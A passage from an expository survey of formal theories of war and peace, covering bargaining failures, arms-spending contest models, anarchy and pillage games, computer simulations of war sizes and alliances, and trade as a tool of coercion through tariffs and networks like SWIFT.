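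Fearon doubted that this problem had started many wars by itself. Europe's leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thought it mainly left less room for agreement when something else went wrong.

The disputed territory may itself be a source of strength, like the Golan Heights or the Czechoslovak borderlands in 1938. Fearon showed in another model that the states still never fight if each small concession shifts power only slightly. The weaker state gives up its land piece by piece rather than fight to avoid the first concession. Powell found that a concession leads to war only if it makes the other side much stronger at once, as giving up a vital mountain pass might.

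### Stakes that nobody can divide

Some disputes seem to allow no compromise. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over the Spanish throne, which two candidates could hardly share. Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war between rational states, but he thought it seldom had, because a state can usually pay for what it can't divide. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba before going to war with Spain over it in 1898. Fearon blamed nationalism and domestic politics, not the land itself, for making it harder for rulers to trade provinces.

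Powell counted indivisible prizes as another case in which states cannot commit themselves to an agreement that both would prefer. If A would win a war for the throne with probability 0.6, the two states could instead hold a lottery that gave A's candidate a 60% chance. The lottery would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.50 and 0.25 from fighting. But if A lost the draw, it would have nothing and could still start a war worth 0.50 to it.

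### Which cause matters most

In *The Reasons for Wars*, Jackson and Morelli (2009) suggest that the length of a war is a clue to its cause. If two states fight because they disagree about their relative strength, the fighting should show who was right, and they can then agree on terms. If neither can trust the other to keep an agreement, the war may go on until one side wins or the costs become overwhelming.

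Powell used similar reasoning to argue that scholars had relied too heavily on private information to explain war. The 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted an average of about 15 months, and only 13 lasted three years or more. But of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After a few years of fighting, government and rebels usually know a lot about each other's strength and determination, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the years that follow.

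His other example was the outbreak of the Second World War. In models based on private information, a state facing demands always prefers to satisfy its adversary once it knows what the adversary wants. But Britain became less willing to satisfy Hitler as it grew surer of his aims. Uncertainty did affect the timing of the war. Hitler told his commanders on 22 August 1939 that the West would probably not intervene, and three days later he postponed the invasion of Poland after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with the Poles. But in the summer of 1940 he attacked Britain because it was standing firm, not because he doubted that it would.

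Later research supports both causes. Alex Weisiger argued in *Logics of War* (2013) that fear of decline led to the longest and deadliest wars, while wars that began in optimism tended to stay limited. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub (2016) measured private information by secret alliances, since a state with a secret ally is stronger than its opponent realises. They found that conflict was more likely where such alliances gave both sides reason for optimism. The findings are compatible because Weisiger's concerns how wars develop and Bas and Schub's concerns how they start. But leaders seldom have only one reason to fight, and a scholar who knows that a war was long may easily find a broken promise behind it.

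Erik Gartzke made a more basic objection in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), which was that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, since many states that have secrets and cannot bind themselves remain at peace. When A takes 0.85 of the territory without knowing B's costs, war depends on which kind of B it faces. If A knew, it would take a different amount. Gartzke concluded that whether a particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance, and compared explaining it to explaining why a coin came up heads. Scholars may still be able to identify what makes war more likely, as they can with traffic accidents.

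Fearon also treated each state as a single decision-maker. Jackson and Morelli add that leaders may want things their people do not. If A's leader expected a war to bring him benefits worth 0.30 that no treaty could provide, such as a firmer hold on office, he would demand at least 0.80, more than the 0.75 B would concede. Jackson and Morelli also add disputes among several parties, in which any agreement would face some coalition able to block it. The earlier contest among three states, where any two could take everything, is the extreme case.

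### Peace as a gain to both sides

A peaceful settlement is as clearly positive-sum, compared with fighting, as the sale of the bicycle. The war in the first example would leave A and B with a total of 0.75, while a settlement would leave them with 1. Sum type alone therefore can't explain the contrast between trade and war.

Secrets can also prevent agreement in trade. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and seller each know only their own limit, no method of bargaining can guarantee every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy. A buyer who bluffs about the most he will pay for a bicycle may lose it, much as a state's bluff may lead to war. Trade and war differ in how promises are enforced, because a court can make a buyer pay, but no court can stop a rising state from using its new strength to break an agreement.

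Refusing a deal is also riskier in war than in trade. A seller who turns down an offer still owns the bicycle, but B could lose the whole territory if it refuses A's terms. Each side's prospects if talks fail depend on its army, so each has a reason to buy a larger one before the talks begin.

### Spending to take

Vilfredo Pareto observed in 1906 that people put their efforts either into producing goods or into appropriating goods that others produced. Economists mostly studied production. *Economics of Conflict*, by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, attributes this to an emphasis on the gains from trade, which led economists to neglect places where nobody fully enforces property rights. *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus* (Skaperdas 2003) points out that the supposedly selfish person of economic theory haggles ruthlessly over prices but never simply takes what he wants.

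Models of taking by force rely on a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's spending on arms into its chance of winning. The most common one, which the economist Gordon Tullock made popular in 1980, is

*p*₁ = *G*₁^*m* / (*G*₁^*m* + *G*₂^*m*),

where *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the amounts the two sides spend and *m* measures how decisive a difference in spending is. If *m* is 1, a side that spends twice as much as its rival is twice as likely to win. If *m* is 2, it is four times as likely.

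Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize of 100 and *m* is 1. The first expects

100*G*₁/(*G*₁ + *G*₂) − *G*₁.

The first rival keeps spending until another dollar would raise its expected winnings by only a dollar, which happens when 100*G*₂/(*G*₁ + *G*₂)² = 1. The second rival does the same, so both spend 25. Each has an even chance of winning 100, so its expected gain after spending is 25. If each spent 5 instead, the odds would be the same and each would expect to gain 45, but then either could do better by spending more. With ten equal rivals, total spending rises to 90.

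If the rivals never fight and instead divide the prize in proportion to their arms, the same calculation applies and they still waste half of the prize.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer began modelling societies without enforced property in the 1980s, and described continuing armed rivalry in a 1988 article. He found that poorer rivals may do relatively well, a surprising result he later called the paradox of power. Suppose one side has resources of 100 and the other has 200. Each divides them between arms and production, and receives a share of their combined output equal to its share of their total arms. Each side then devotes 75 to arms, which leaves the poorer side producing 25 and the richer side 125. Because their arms are equal, they split the output evenly and each ends up with 75. The poorer side is fighting for a share of a large output to which it contributes little, while the richer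 side gives up valuable production whenever it adds arms.

### Hirshleifer's spontaneous order

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, defined anarchy as a system in which people can seize and defend resources with no authority regulating them. He argued that anarchy was a spontaneous order, like a market, rather than chaos. He concluded that it could last only if fighting had strongly diminishing returns, meaning that *m* was low enough, and everyone earned enough to survive.

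In his model, rivals fight over resources such as land, not just over what those resources produce. A rival who wins land can support a larger army and may then win more. Suppose *m* is 1 and one side's army is 10% larger. That side wins 10% more land than its rival, so if each side keeps devoting the same share of its resources to fighting as before, its next army is 21% larger. The gap keeps growing until one side has everything. When *m* is less than 1, each gain is smaller than the last and the border settles. If one side devotes twice as large a share of its resources to fighting as its rival, it eventually holds 2 to the power *m*/(1 − *m*) times as much land.

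| Decisiveness (*m*) | Final ratio of land if one side devotes twice the share to fighting | Share that each of two equal rivals devotes to fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 0.67 | 4 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 512 to 1 | 82% |

Order is therefore possible well below *m* = 1, but it becomes more expensive and more precarious as fighting becomes more decisive.

The second condition limits how many rivals there can be. Suppose they share resources of 100, *m* is two-thirds, and each needs an income of 9 to stay alive. Four equal rivals have 25 each, devote 60% of that to fighting, and have 10 left to live on. Five have 20 each and devote about 62% to fighting, which leaves less than 8, too little to survive on. A newcomer takes some of the resources and makes everyone else devote a larger proportion of what remains to fighting, whereas a new trader in an ordinary market gives the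 others one more person to deal with.

When the conditions fail, anarchy may give way to a hierarchy or to what Hirshleifer called amorphy, a formless state in which nobody holds resources securely enough to have a territory. He applied the theory to animals as well as people.

Hirshleifer's model explains how order can emerge among armed rivals, as Waltz had also tried to do, but it has a definite threshold. The resulting order may have little to recommend it. At *m* = 0.9, two peaceful-looking neighbours with a stable border would devote four-fifths of their resources to defending it. Dowd (1997), in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, objected that the model covers only anarchy in which people settle disputes by violence. People without a government may also agree on rules or arbitrators, which Hirshleifer's model does not allow.

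### When rivals leave their weapons at home

With Tullock's formula, two rivals can never both remain unarmed, because a single soldier would be certain to defeat an opponent with none. A different formula may change this result. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, found that people without property rights may refrain from conflict even if they meet only once and have no future dealings to protect.

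In his model, two people each divide their resources between arms and useful work. They produce something jointly, and their arms determine who gets it. Making weapons increases a person's chance of winning the output, or their share of it, but reduces the output. Neither makes weapons if the first ones would increase their maker's chance of winning by a smaller proportion than the lost work would reduce the output. This happens only if weapons are not very effective and the two people's contributions to the work are similar enough.

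For example, suppose the output is 100 if both work all day, and a 10% cut in either person's hours reduces it by about 5%. Suppose also that each day of arming multiplies a person's odds of winning by *e*^*k*, where *e* is about 2.718. If *k* is 1 or less, neither arms and each expects 50. If *k* is 2, each spends half the day arming, the output falls to 50 and each expects 25.

If *k* is 0.8 but output depends three times as much on the second person's work as on the first's, the second person still works all day, because arming would reduce output too much. The first spends about 29% of the day arming. Output falls to about 92, of which the armed person expects about 51 and the unarmed one about 41. A person has less power the more valuable their work is, and Skaperdas pointed out that cooperation in this sense is compatible with one person dominating the other.

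Two countries whose factories depend on each other's parts would be in a similar position if a war stopped production. But their restraint would come from what they produce together, so the model is little help in explaining a dispute between two states over an empty province, which yields the same amount no matter how many soldiers they raise.

### Jungles and pillage

Theorists have found it easier to get orderly results by assuming that force uses up no resources and that its outcome is certain. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein ranked everyone in a society from strongest to weakest. A stronger person can take anything a weaker one has, without a fight and without losing anything. An equilibrium is an allocation in which nobody wants anything that a weaker person holds.

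Suppose Ada is stronger than Ben, who is stronger than Cal, and there are three houses, by the river, on the hill and in the wood. Everyone likes the river house best and the wood house least. Ada takes the river house, Ben the hill house and Cal the wood house, and neither Ben nor Cal can take a better house from its stronger occupant. This allocation is efficient, since no exchange would help one of them without hurting another. A market could produce the same allocation if Ada started out owning the river house, Ben the hill house and Cal the wood house, with the river house priced highest and the wood house lowest. In the version with divisible goods, Piccione and Rubinstein assumed a limit to how much each person can use, so the strongest eventually stops taking.

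James Jordan's *Pillage and Property* (2006) models "pillage games", in which people can combine against the strong and any coalition can take the wealth of a less powerful one at no cost. In one version, a coalition's power is the total wealth of its members. Power then changes with every seizure, so no characteristic function can list what each coalition can secure.

Suppose three people have 50, 25 and 25. The richest could rob either of the others, since neither could resist alone. But after robbing one, the richest would have 75 and could rob the other too. If the third person foresees this and helps the victim, the two have 50 together, and the robbery fails. The division is stable as long as people hold these expectations. An even split between two people, with nothing for the third, needs no such foresight, because the two are equally strong. Niou and Ordeshook's balance of power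 also depended on one state having exactly half of the total.

These models assume that taking, like exchange in the theory of markets, happens at once and without dispute. Nobody has to buy weapons or persuade anyone of their strength. If Ben thought he might be stronger than Ada, or if she lost more by evicting him than the river house was worth, the ranking alone would no longer determine who lived where.

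### The price of an armed peace

States that have to buy weapons may spend heavily on them even if they never go to war. Powell argues that if two states are very patient, and war would destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than they spend every year on deterring each other, at least one of them would rather fight. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war", though he apparently believed that deterrence would work.

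Fearon examined the cost of arms in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018). In his model, two states decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. They can use arms to conquer, to deter, or to get their way in other disputes. The states can limit their arms by threatening to retaliate against a build-up, but they cannot safely disarm, because a state that secretly armed and conquered its neighbour would face no retaliation.

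A simplified example shows how the cost arises. Suppose two very patient states each have an income of 100 a year and spend *s* of it on arms. An attacker can secretly spend its whole income on weapons for one year. Defence has the advantage, so the attacker wins with probability 100/(100 + 5*s*). The winner takes both incomes and needs no more weapons, but war permanently destroys 30% of their combined income. The loser gets nothing. An attack is therefore worth 14,000/(100 + 5*s*) a year, compared with 100 − *s* in peace. Peace is safe only if each state spends at least 11.7. If spending rises above about 68, peace costs so much that attacking becomes the better choice again, as in Powell's argument.

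| Share of income that war destroys | Least safe spending if an attacker can secretly spend 100 | Least safe spending if an attacker can secretly spend 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11.7 | 4.7 |
| 40% | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| 50% or more | 0 | 0 |

Both states would rather spend nothing on arms, and their only quarrel is that each has something worth taking. They need fewer arms if better monitoring limits how much an attacker can build before its neighbour notices, or if conquered territory becomes less profitable. The figures cover only what the states need to deter an attack. If arms also improve a state's terms in other disputes, as they do in Fearon's model, each state has a reason to buy more, like the two rivals who each spent 25 on a prize of 100.

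## Computer and network models of alliances, war and trade, 1977 to 2026

A theorist can work out on paper what two or three states will do, but this is impractical for fifty states that fight, absorb one another and change partners. Some political scientists therefore wrote rules for how states behave into computer programs and ran them to see what kind of world resulted. Economists later used the mathematics of networks to study the same problem.

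### Conquest on a map

In *National and International Systems*, Bremer (1970) took a simulation of relations between countries that people and a computer ran together, and replaced the people with programmed rules. In 1977 he and Michael Mihalka published a model in which states on a map of hexagons could conquer their neighbours. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll extended it in 1990, and in 1997 Lars-Erik Cederman published a model in which borders move as states absorb one another. Majeski (2004) writes in *Asymmetric Power Among Agents and the Generation and Maintenance of Cooperation* that scholars built these models partly to test realism, the school of thought to which Waltz belonged.

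*The management of power in a warring state system* used a large simulation to compare three policies: balancing against powerful states, collective security (in which all states are supposed to defend any victim of attack) and laissez-faire. Collective security tended to do best at helping individual states survive and at preserving the system. But a programmer can instruct simulated states to help a victim, whereas real states may prefer to leave the fighting to others.

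Majeski built a model without conquest. Sixty states start at random places on a grid of 400 squares and repeatedly play a game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken, with their neighbours. Each state bases its choice only on its last encounter with that neighbour. Successful states produce copies of themselves, some with slightly different strategies, and states that run out of resources disappear. Majeski then made some states more powerful than others. In one version, powerful states earned more from every outcome of the game. In another, some states could refuse to deal with a weaker neighbour that had often defected. Both changes made cooperation much more likely to survive, especially the power to refuse, which any trader in an ordinary market already has.

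### The sizes of wars

The physicist Lewis Richardson collected figures on deadly conflicts from 1820 to 1945, including some within countries. He counted 188 that killed about 1,000 people, 63 that killed about 10,000, 24 that killed about 100,000, 5 that killed about a million, and the two world wars. Cederman (2001), in *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size*, found a similar pattern in wars between states from 1820 to 1997. The share of wars that kill more than *s* people is proportional to *s*^−0.41, a type of relationship called a power law. So of 100 wars that kill more than 1,000 people, about 39 kill more than 10,000, 15 more than 100,000, 6 more than a million and 2 more than 10 million. Cederman (2008) put the number of wars at 97 and showed that they fit the pattern closely.

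Cederman wanted to know whether states following simple rules would produce wars in similar proportions. His model starts with 900 tiny states on a square grid. They collect resources from their provinces, in full near the capital but only about a fifth from far away. They divide their forces among their borders, sending most of them where neighbours are strong or fighting is under way. A state normally treats each neighbour as that neighbour treated it, but it attacks without provocation if it has a local advantage of about 2.2 to 1. The winner takes territory. Troops sent to one border are unavailable at another, so a state under attack becomes an easier target for its other neighbours, and a war can spread even though the model has no alliances.

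In one run, 66 states were left after 500 periods, and their borders had mostly stopped moving. Cederman then introduced a military innovation that reduced the advantage needed for an attack by 10%. Each period, every state without the innovation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of adopting it. Many of the wars that followed were tiny, but the largest was 881 times the size of the smallest. By period 10,000, only six states remained.

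The exponent in this run was about −0.36, close to the −0.41 for historical wars. The comparison is loose, because Cederman measured historical wars by deaths but simulated wars by how many pairs of states fought and for how long. He also repeated the simulation 30 times for each of three sizes of innovation. Larger innovations made big wars relatively more common, and the exponent went from −0.75 with a 5% change to −0.41 with a 15% change.

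Cederman compared international politics to a sandpile, where an extra grain usually dislodges little sand but occasionally sets off an avalanche. Physicists call this self-organised criticality, because the pile reaches this state without anyone adjusting it. Cederman's model did need adjusting, and he admitted that calibrating it had been difficult, that its states fought too often to be realistic for Europe, and that the range of settings that worked was probably too narrow. In the published version, *Modeling the Size of Wars* (2003), Cederman concluded that the pattern depends on technological change and on decisions to fight that involve some chance.

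If the sandpile comparison is right, a balance of power is only a pause between disturbances. Cederman therefore thought Waltz was wrong to model international politics on markets in equilibrium. But other processes can produce the same distribution of war sizes. If a war of any size has a 39% chance of growing to ten times that size before it ends, a model can reproduce the historical pattern without including borders or military innovations. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) reports that civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, while wars between states remain at risk of escalating further. It finds that this difference can explain both Richardson's pattern and why the two kinds of war have differed in size.

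A model with the same rules for every century may also leave out too much. Cederman, Warren and Sornette argue in *Testing Clausewitz* that mass nationalism after the French Revolution transformed how states fought, and they look for evidence in the sizes of wars.

All this work belongs to complexity theory, the study of how large-scale patterns arise from many interacting parts. Some international relations scholars do focus on complexity. The *American Political Science Review* published Cederman's article on war sizes, and *International Studies Quarterly* published Majeski's. In 2001 Cederman complained that his colleagues paid little attention to Richardson's finding, and that a comprehensive survey of quantitative research on war had not mentioned it. Clauset (2020), by contrast, describes Richardson's ideas about large conflicts as central to the study of political conflict. Economists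 have had similar trouble with emergent patterns. City sizes, like war sizes, follow a power law, and Cederman quotes Paul Krugman's 1995 admission that this was a major embarrassment for economic theory.

### One rule for countries and companies

Cederman left alliances out of his model of war sizes. In 1993, the political scientists Robert Axelrod and D. Scott Bennett had proposed a way to predict them, called landscape theory. It assumes that each country wants to be in the same camp as its friends and in a different camp from its rivals, and cares most about the large ones. A division of countries into two camps has a total "energy", which is lower when more of these wishes are met:

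*E* = sum over all pairs of *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ*p*ᵢⱼ*d*ᵢⱼ.

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the sizes of two countries, *p*ᵢⱼ is positive if they are friendly and negative if they are hostile, and *d*ᵢⱼ is 1 if they are in different camps and 0 if they are in the same one. Countries change camps one at a time, each for its own benefit, until none would gain by moving.

Suppose A, B and C each have size 1. A and B are friendly, with a *p* of 1, and both are hostile to C, with a *p* of −1. Putting A and B together against C gives an energy of −2, and every other division gives 0. But if all three are hostile to one another, any division of two against one gives −2, so the theory does not predict which pair will form. Any division into two camps then leaves a pair of enemies together, which physicists call frustration.

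Axelrod and Bennett applied the theory to seventeen European countries, using 1936 data on factors such as religion, border disputes and past wars. Of the 65,536 ways to divide the countries into two camps, the one with the lowest energy matched the sides in the Second World War except for Poland and Portugal. A random division would do this well only about once in 425 tries, but anyone who followed European politics in 1936 could also have done much better than chance. With three colleagues, Axelrod and Bennett later applied similar reasoning to nine computer companies choosing between rival standards for the Unix operating system in 1988. They assumed that a company prefers a large alliance but wants to avoid its closest competitors.

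The physicist Serge Galam objected in *Comment on "A landscape theory of aggregation"* (1998) that the theory's conclusions did not follow from its equations. Galam wrote that Axelrod and Bennett had used frustration to explain why alignments were unstable, but that the model they built from their data contained no frustration. It had only two energy minima, and a change of variables made it equivalent to a model of a simple magnet, in which every part tends to line up with the rest. Galam had published the proof in a physics journal, along with a different model meant to explain why the Cold War blocs were stable and why eastern Europe fragmented after the Warsaw Pact collapsed.

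*Response to Galam's Comment* defends the theory by citing its record, including its success with the seventeen countries. This does not answer Galam, who criticized the explanation. If the data contained no frustration, they already divided Europe into two camps of friends, and the model only had to find them.

### Why purely military alliances do not last

Real alliances rarely divide countries into two separate camps. The United States, for example, has been allied with both India and Pakistan. In *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, Jackson and Nei (2015) looked at 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 in which at least one side had three or more countries. They found no war in which each side's members were all allied with one another. They therefore modelled alliances as a network, in which a country's allies need not be allied with one another.

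In their model, a country can attack together with any of its allies, and the victim's other allies defend it. The attackers win if their combined strength is more than γ times that of the defenders. A γ above 1 means that defence has the advantage. A network is war-stable if it meets three conditions:

- No country is vulnerable to a successful attack.
- No two countries could make some country vulnerable by forming a new alliance.
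- Every alliance is necessary, in the sense that either partner would become vulnerable without it.

The last condition reflects the assumption that alliances cost something to maintain, even if only a little.

No network that contains an alliance can meet all three conditions. Suppose A needs its alliance with B. Then, without B, A would lose to an attack led by some other country, C. C cannot already be allied with B, or it could have recruited B for the attack. But C can now offer B an alliance. If B accepts, A loses a defender and the attackers gain a member, so they win. An attacker can therefore gain by recruiting any ally that a country needs for its defence. The same problem arose when three states had a territory to divide, because the one left out could always tempt away one of the others.

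The only possible exception is a world without alliances, which is war-stable if no two countries could together defeat a third. With three equally strong countries, this requires γ to be at least 2. If γ is 1.5, no country can conquer another alone, but any two can defeat the third together, and no set of alliances prevents this.

The theorem holds for any distribution of military strength, but it depends on which countries can fight together. If every attacker must be allied with every other attacker, while the victim's allies need not be allied with one another, attackers find it harder to assemble a winning group. Stable networks then exist if attack has the advantage and there are enough equally strong countries.

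### How trade can hold alliances together

Jackson and Nei then added trade. In this version, a link between two countries lets them trade as well as cooperate militarily, so they may keep it even if neither needs it for defence. A country can then have more allies than it needs, so losing one no longer leaves it exposed to attack. Conquering a trading partner also means losing the trade.

Jackson and Nei found two ways in which trade can produce stability among countries of equal strength. In one, countries have few trading partners in common, so enough of a victim's allies stay out of any attack to defend it. For example, if each country does best with ten trading partners and no two countries have more than two in common, the network is stable as long as γ is at least 11/7 (about 1.57), however much there is to gain from conquest.

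If trade is valuable enough compared with conquest, the pattern of links doesn't matter and γ needs to be only 11/9, or about 1.22. A single country can't defeat an equal when defence has the advantage, so at least two attackers have to share the spoils. If conquering a country is worth 10, each attacker gets at most 5, so a trading partner that would lose trade worth 6 will not join the attack.

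This second condition is harder to meet than it looks. Jackson and Nei assume that each additional partner is worth no more than the one before, and that countries add partners until another is not worth the cost. Losing one of ten interchangeable partners may therefore do a country very little harm. But postwar alliances consist largely of regional groups whose members share many allies, so their stability in the model depends on the second condition.

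The model also assumes that allies will defend a victim whenever they can succeed. This leaves out the problem of three allies who would each prefer the others to pay for an army corps. Jackson and Nei assume that countries with substantial trade have the interest and the contacts to cooperate militarily, so they do not require a formal treaty. Their example is American help for Kuwait in the 1991 Gulf War.

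### Does trade prevent war?

Jackson and Nei's data show a large change after the Second World War.

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| **Average alliances per country** | 2.5 (1816–1950) | 10.5 (1951–2003) |
| **Share of alliances that still existed five years later** | 0.695 (1816–1950) | 0.949 (1950–2003) |
| **Wars per pair of countries per year** | 0.00056 (1820–1959) | 0.00005 (1960–2000) |
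| **Wars per country per year** | 0.012 (1820–1959) | 0.004 (1960–2000) |

Wars per pair of countries fell partly because the number of countries grew, from 23 in 1816 to 192 in 2003. This raised the number of pairs from 253 to 18,336, and many of the new pairs were too far apart to fight. Wars per country fell by only two-thirds. Jackson and Nei also counted wars and lesser military disputes together, and that rate per pair fell by half.

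Nuclear weapons arrived at about the same time. Jackson and Nei argue that these weapons cannot explain the change alone, because without trade no network of alliances is stable, whatever the military technology. If every country had nuclear weapons, peace might be stable, but in the model no country would have allies. But the version without trade assumes that the winner of a war always gains more than it loses, while nuclear weapons may keep the peace by making even victory ruinous. They could therefore have reduced the number of wars, even if something else increased the number of alliances.

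The timing of the growth in trade also does not fit the decline in war well. World exports of goods were 11.9% of output in 1913, just before the First World War, but only 7.1% in 1950, and they did not return to the 1913 level until about 1973. Yet wars per pair of countries fell almost as sharply with 1950 as the dividing line, from 0.00059 a year to 0.00006. The number of trading partners may fit better than the volume of trade. Pacific Standard's *War and Peace … and International Trade* reports that the average country had about three partners in 1870 and later had between 17 and 34, depending on the definition. Jackson and Nei suggest that trade links before 1914 were not yet strong enough to prevent war, and that France and Russia had regained strength relative to Germany and Austria-Hungary. This may be right, but they do not say how much trade would have been enough.

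Having many partners may even make war more likely. In a study of 1950 to 2000, the economists Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found that two countries that traded more with each other were less likely to have a military dispute. But when one of them traded more with the rest of the world, a dispute between the two became more likely. A country that buys all its grain from a neighbour would suffer much more from a war between them than one that can buy most of it elsewhere. Jackson and Nei reply that the study included minor disputes, which might reflect posturing or more frequent contact. But in their own model too, a country with many interchangeable partners loses little by attacking one of them.

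Jackson and Nei tested their predictions on data from 1950 to 2000. Among countries within 1,000 kilometres of each other, those that traded more were much less likely to be at war. They estimated that a typical difference in trade between pairs reduces the odds of war almost to zero, but this probably means only that very few neighbours with substantial trade fought at all. War also interrupts trade, so Jackson and Nei repeated the test using only the first year of each war. The effect was still negative but much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for the same pair appearing in the data year after year.

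They also found that having ten more trading partners was associated with less than half the odds of being at war. This result was only weakly significant, and not significant once they controlled for lasting differences between countries. The data therefore show that countries with many trading partners fight less, but give much weaker evidence that a country becomes more peaceful when it gains partners.

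Some of the influence may run from alliances to trade. Jackson and Nei cite research showing that alliances increased trade between 1960 and 1990, and *Alliance Networks and Trade* (Haim 2015) examines how indirect ties, such as a shared ally, affect trade. Wealth could also explain the link between trade and peace. In an interview, *Matthew O. Jackson* (Mooney 2014), Jackson pointed out that the deadliest conflict since 1945, the Second Congo War, involved eight African countries with few trade ties. But these countries were also poor, and some had weak governments, so the example cannot separate the effect of trade from that of poverty and instability. Jackson and Nei argue that trade may account for much of the peace between democracies, because established democracies tend to be richer and to trade more.

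Chance may also explain part of the record. Given the frequency and sizes of wars that Cederman found for 1820 to 1997, a war that kills more than 10 million people would occur about once every 80 years. If such wars began at random, the chance of having none between 1946 and 2026 would be slightly more than one in three, even with no change in international politics. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the fall in the number of wars of all sizes.

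Jackson and Nei's data end before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia's extensive trade with the rest of Europe, much of it in oil and gas, did not prevent the invasion. Ukraine's partners sent it weapons and money, much as we would expect from the model, but they did not send their armies to fight.

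## Trade as a means of coercion, 1945 to 2026

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how trade that benefits two countries can give one of them power over the other. In 2022, for example, two months after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped selling gas to Poland and Bulgaria because they had refused to pay for it in roubles. Bulgaria had been buying most of its gas from Russia.

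### Gains that create dependence

Suppose a small country gains 40 a year by selling wheat to a large neighbour, and would gain 25 by selling it elsewhere. If the neighbour stopped buying, the small country would lose 15 a year. It should therefore give in to any demand that costs it less than 15 a year, provided it believes the threat. The neighbour can increase its power by making the alternatives worse or the trade better. If it paid 10 more a year for the wheat, the small country would stand to lose 25 instead of 15.

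Hirschman called this the influence effect. In the 1930s, Germany bought farm products from the poorer countries of south-eastern Europe on generous terms. By 1938 it was buying more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied only a percent or two of Germany's imports. Ending the trade would therefore have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany.

The large neighbour also loses something by stopping the trade, so its threat can be hard to believe for the same reason as a threat of war. But the loss may be small, and a government can stop buying wheat for a month and then start again. It can therefore carry out a few threats to show that it means them, which it could not do with nuclear war.

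Hirschman advised small countries to spread their trade among many partners, and he devised an index to measure how concentrated a country's trade was. The modern version squares each partner's share of the country's trade and adds the results, so a country with one partner scores 1 and a country that trades equally with ten scores 0.1. According to the economist Barry Eichengreen, Hirschman's book, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, received one brief summary in the *American Political Science Review*, and economists rarely cited it. It has since become a founding text of geoeconomics, the study of how states use trade and finance to gain power.

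### The tariff game

A large country can gain from a tariff without threatening anybody. Suppose countries A and B each buy 30 crates of goods from the other at $30 a crate. Buyers take one crate fewer for every dollar the price rises, and sellers supply one crate fewer for every dollar it falls. If A imposes a tariff of $20 a crate, B's sellers can pass on only half of it. A's buyers pay $40, the sellers keep $20, and trade in these goods falls to 20 crates.

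A's buyers lose $250, but its government collects $400, so A gains $150. B's sellers lose $250. The table shows each country's total gain from trade, including any tariff revenue.

| | B: no tariff | B: tariff |
|---|---|---|
| **A: no tariff** | 900, 900 | 650, 1,050 |
| **A: tariff** | 1,050, 650 | 800, 800 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual tariffs leave each country $100 worse off than free trade would. If the game repeats every year, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain free trade, provided each country weights next year's payoff at least 0.6 times as much as this year's.

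A gains from the tariff only if it buys enough to push down the sellers' price, which a small country cannot do. If the sellers could get $30 elsewhere, the same tariff would raise the price A's buyers pay to $50 and cut imports to 10 crates. The buyers would lose $400, the government would collect $200, and A would be $200 worse off.

Hirschman wanted to transfer the power to regulate trade from individual nations to an international authority. Governments kept this power but accepted limits on it. In 1947, 23 countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which set ceilings on their tariffs. With some exceptions, a member that lowered a tariff for one member had to lower it for all. If a member broke its promise, those it harmed could withdraw concessions of similar value. In the table, B can answer A's tariff with one that costs A $250, which leaves A with $800 instead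 of the $900 it had before imposing its tariff. The economists Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger argued in 1999 that such reciprocity works because it stops governments from profiting at the expense of foreign sellers.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) took over from GATT in 1995 and added a court-like procedure for settling disputes. The WTO can find that a member has broken its rules and authorise others to retaliate, but it cannot collect a fine or remove a tariff. A small country that retaliates may hurt itself more than the offender. The rules also allow members to restrict trade for essential security reasons, and WTO panels have rarely had to decide how far that exception extends. In December 2019 the WTO's appeals body could no longer hear cases because the United States had blocked new appointments.

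### Hubs and chokepoints

Trade also depends on networks that carry money and information, and these often have a centre. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that a state with authority over the centre can use it in two ways. It can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. It can also cut others off from the network, which they call the chokepoint effect.

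Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels through which banks send one another payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that a New York bank was developing. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Each bank that joined made it more useful to the rest, and a bank that left on its own would have had hardly any others to message.

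SWIFT's founders did not set out to build an instrument of foreign policy, and its central position was as unplanned as that of Adam Smith's Amsterdam. In 1992 an international body that combats money laundering asked for SWIFT's records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury demanded them by subpoena. SWIFT could not easily refuse this time because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia, and for years it secretly helped the Treasury trace money going to terrorists.

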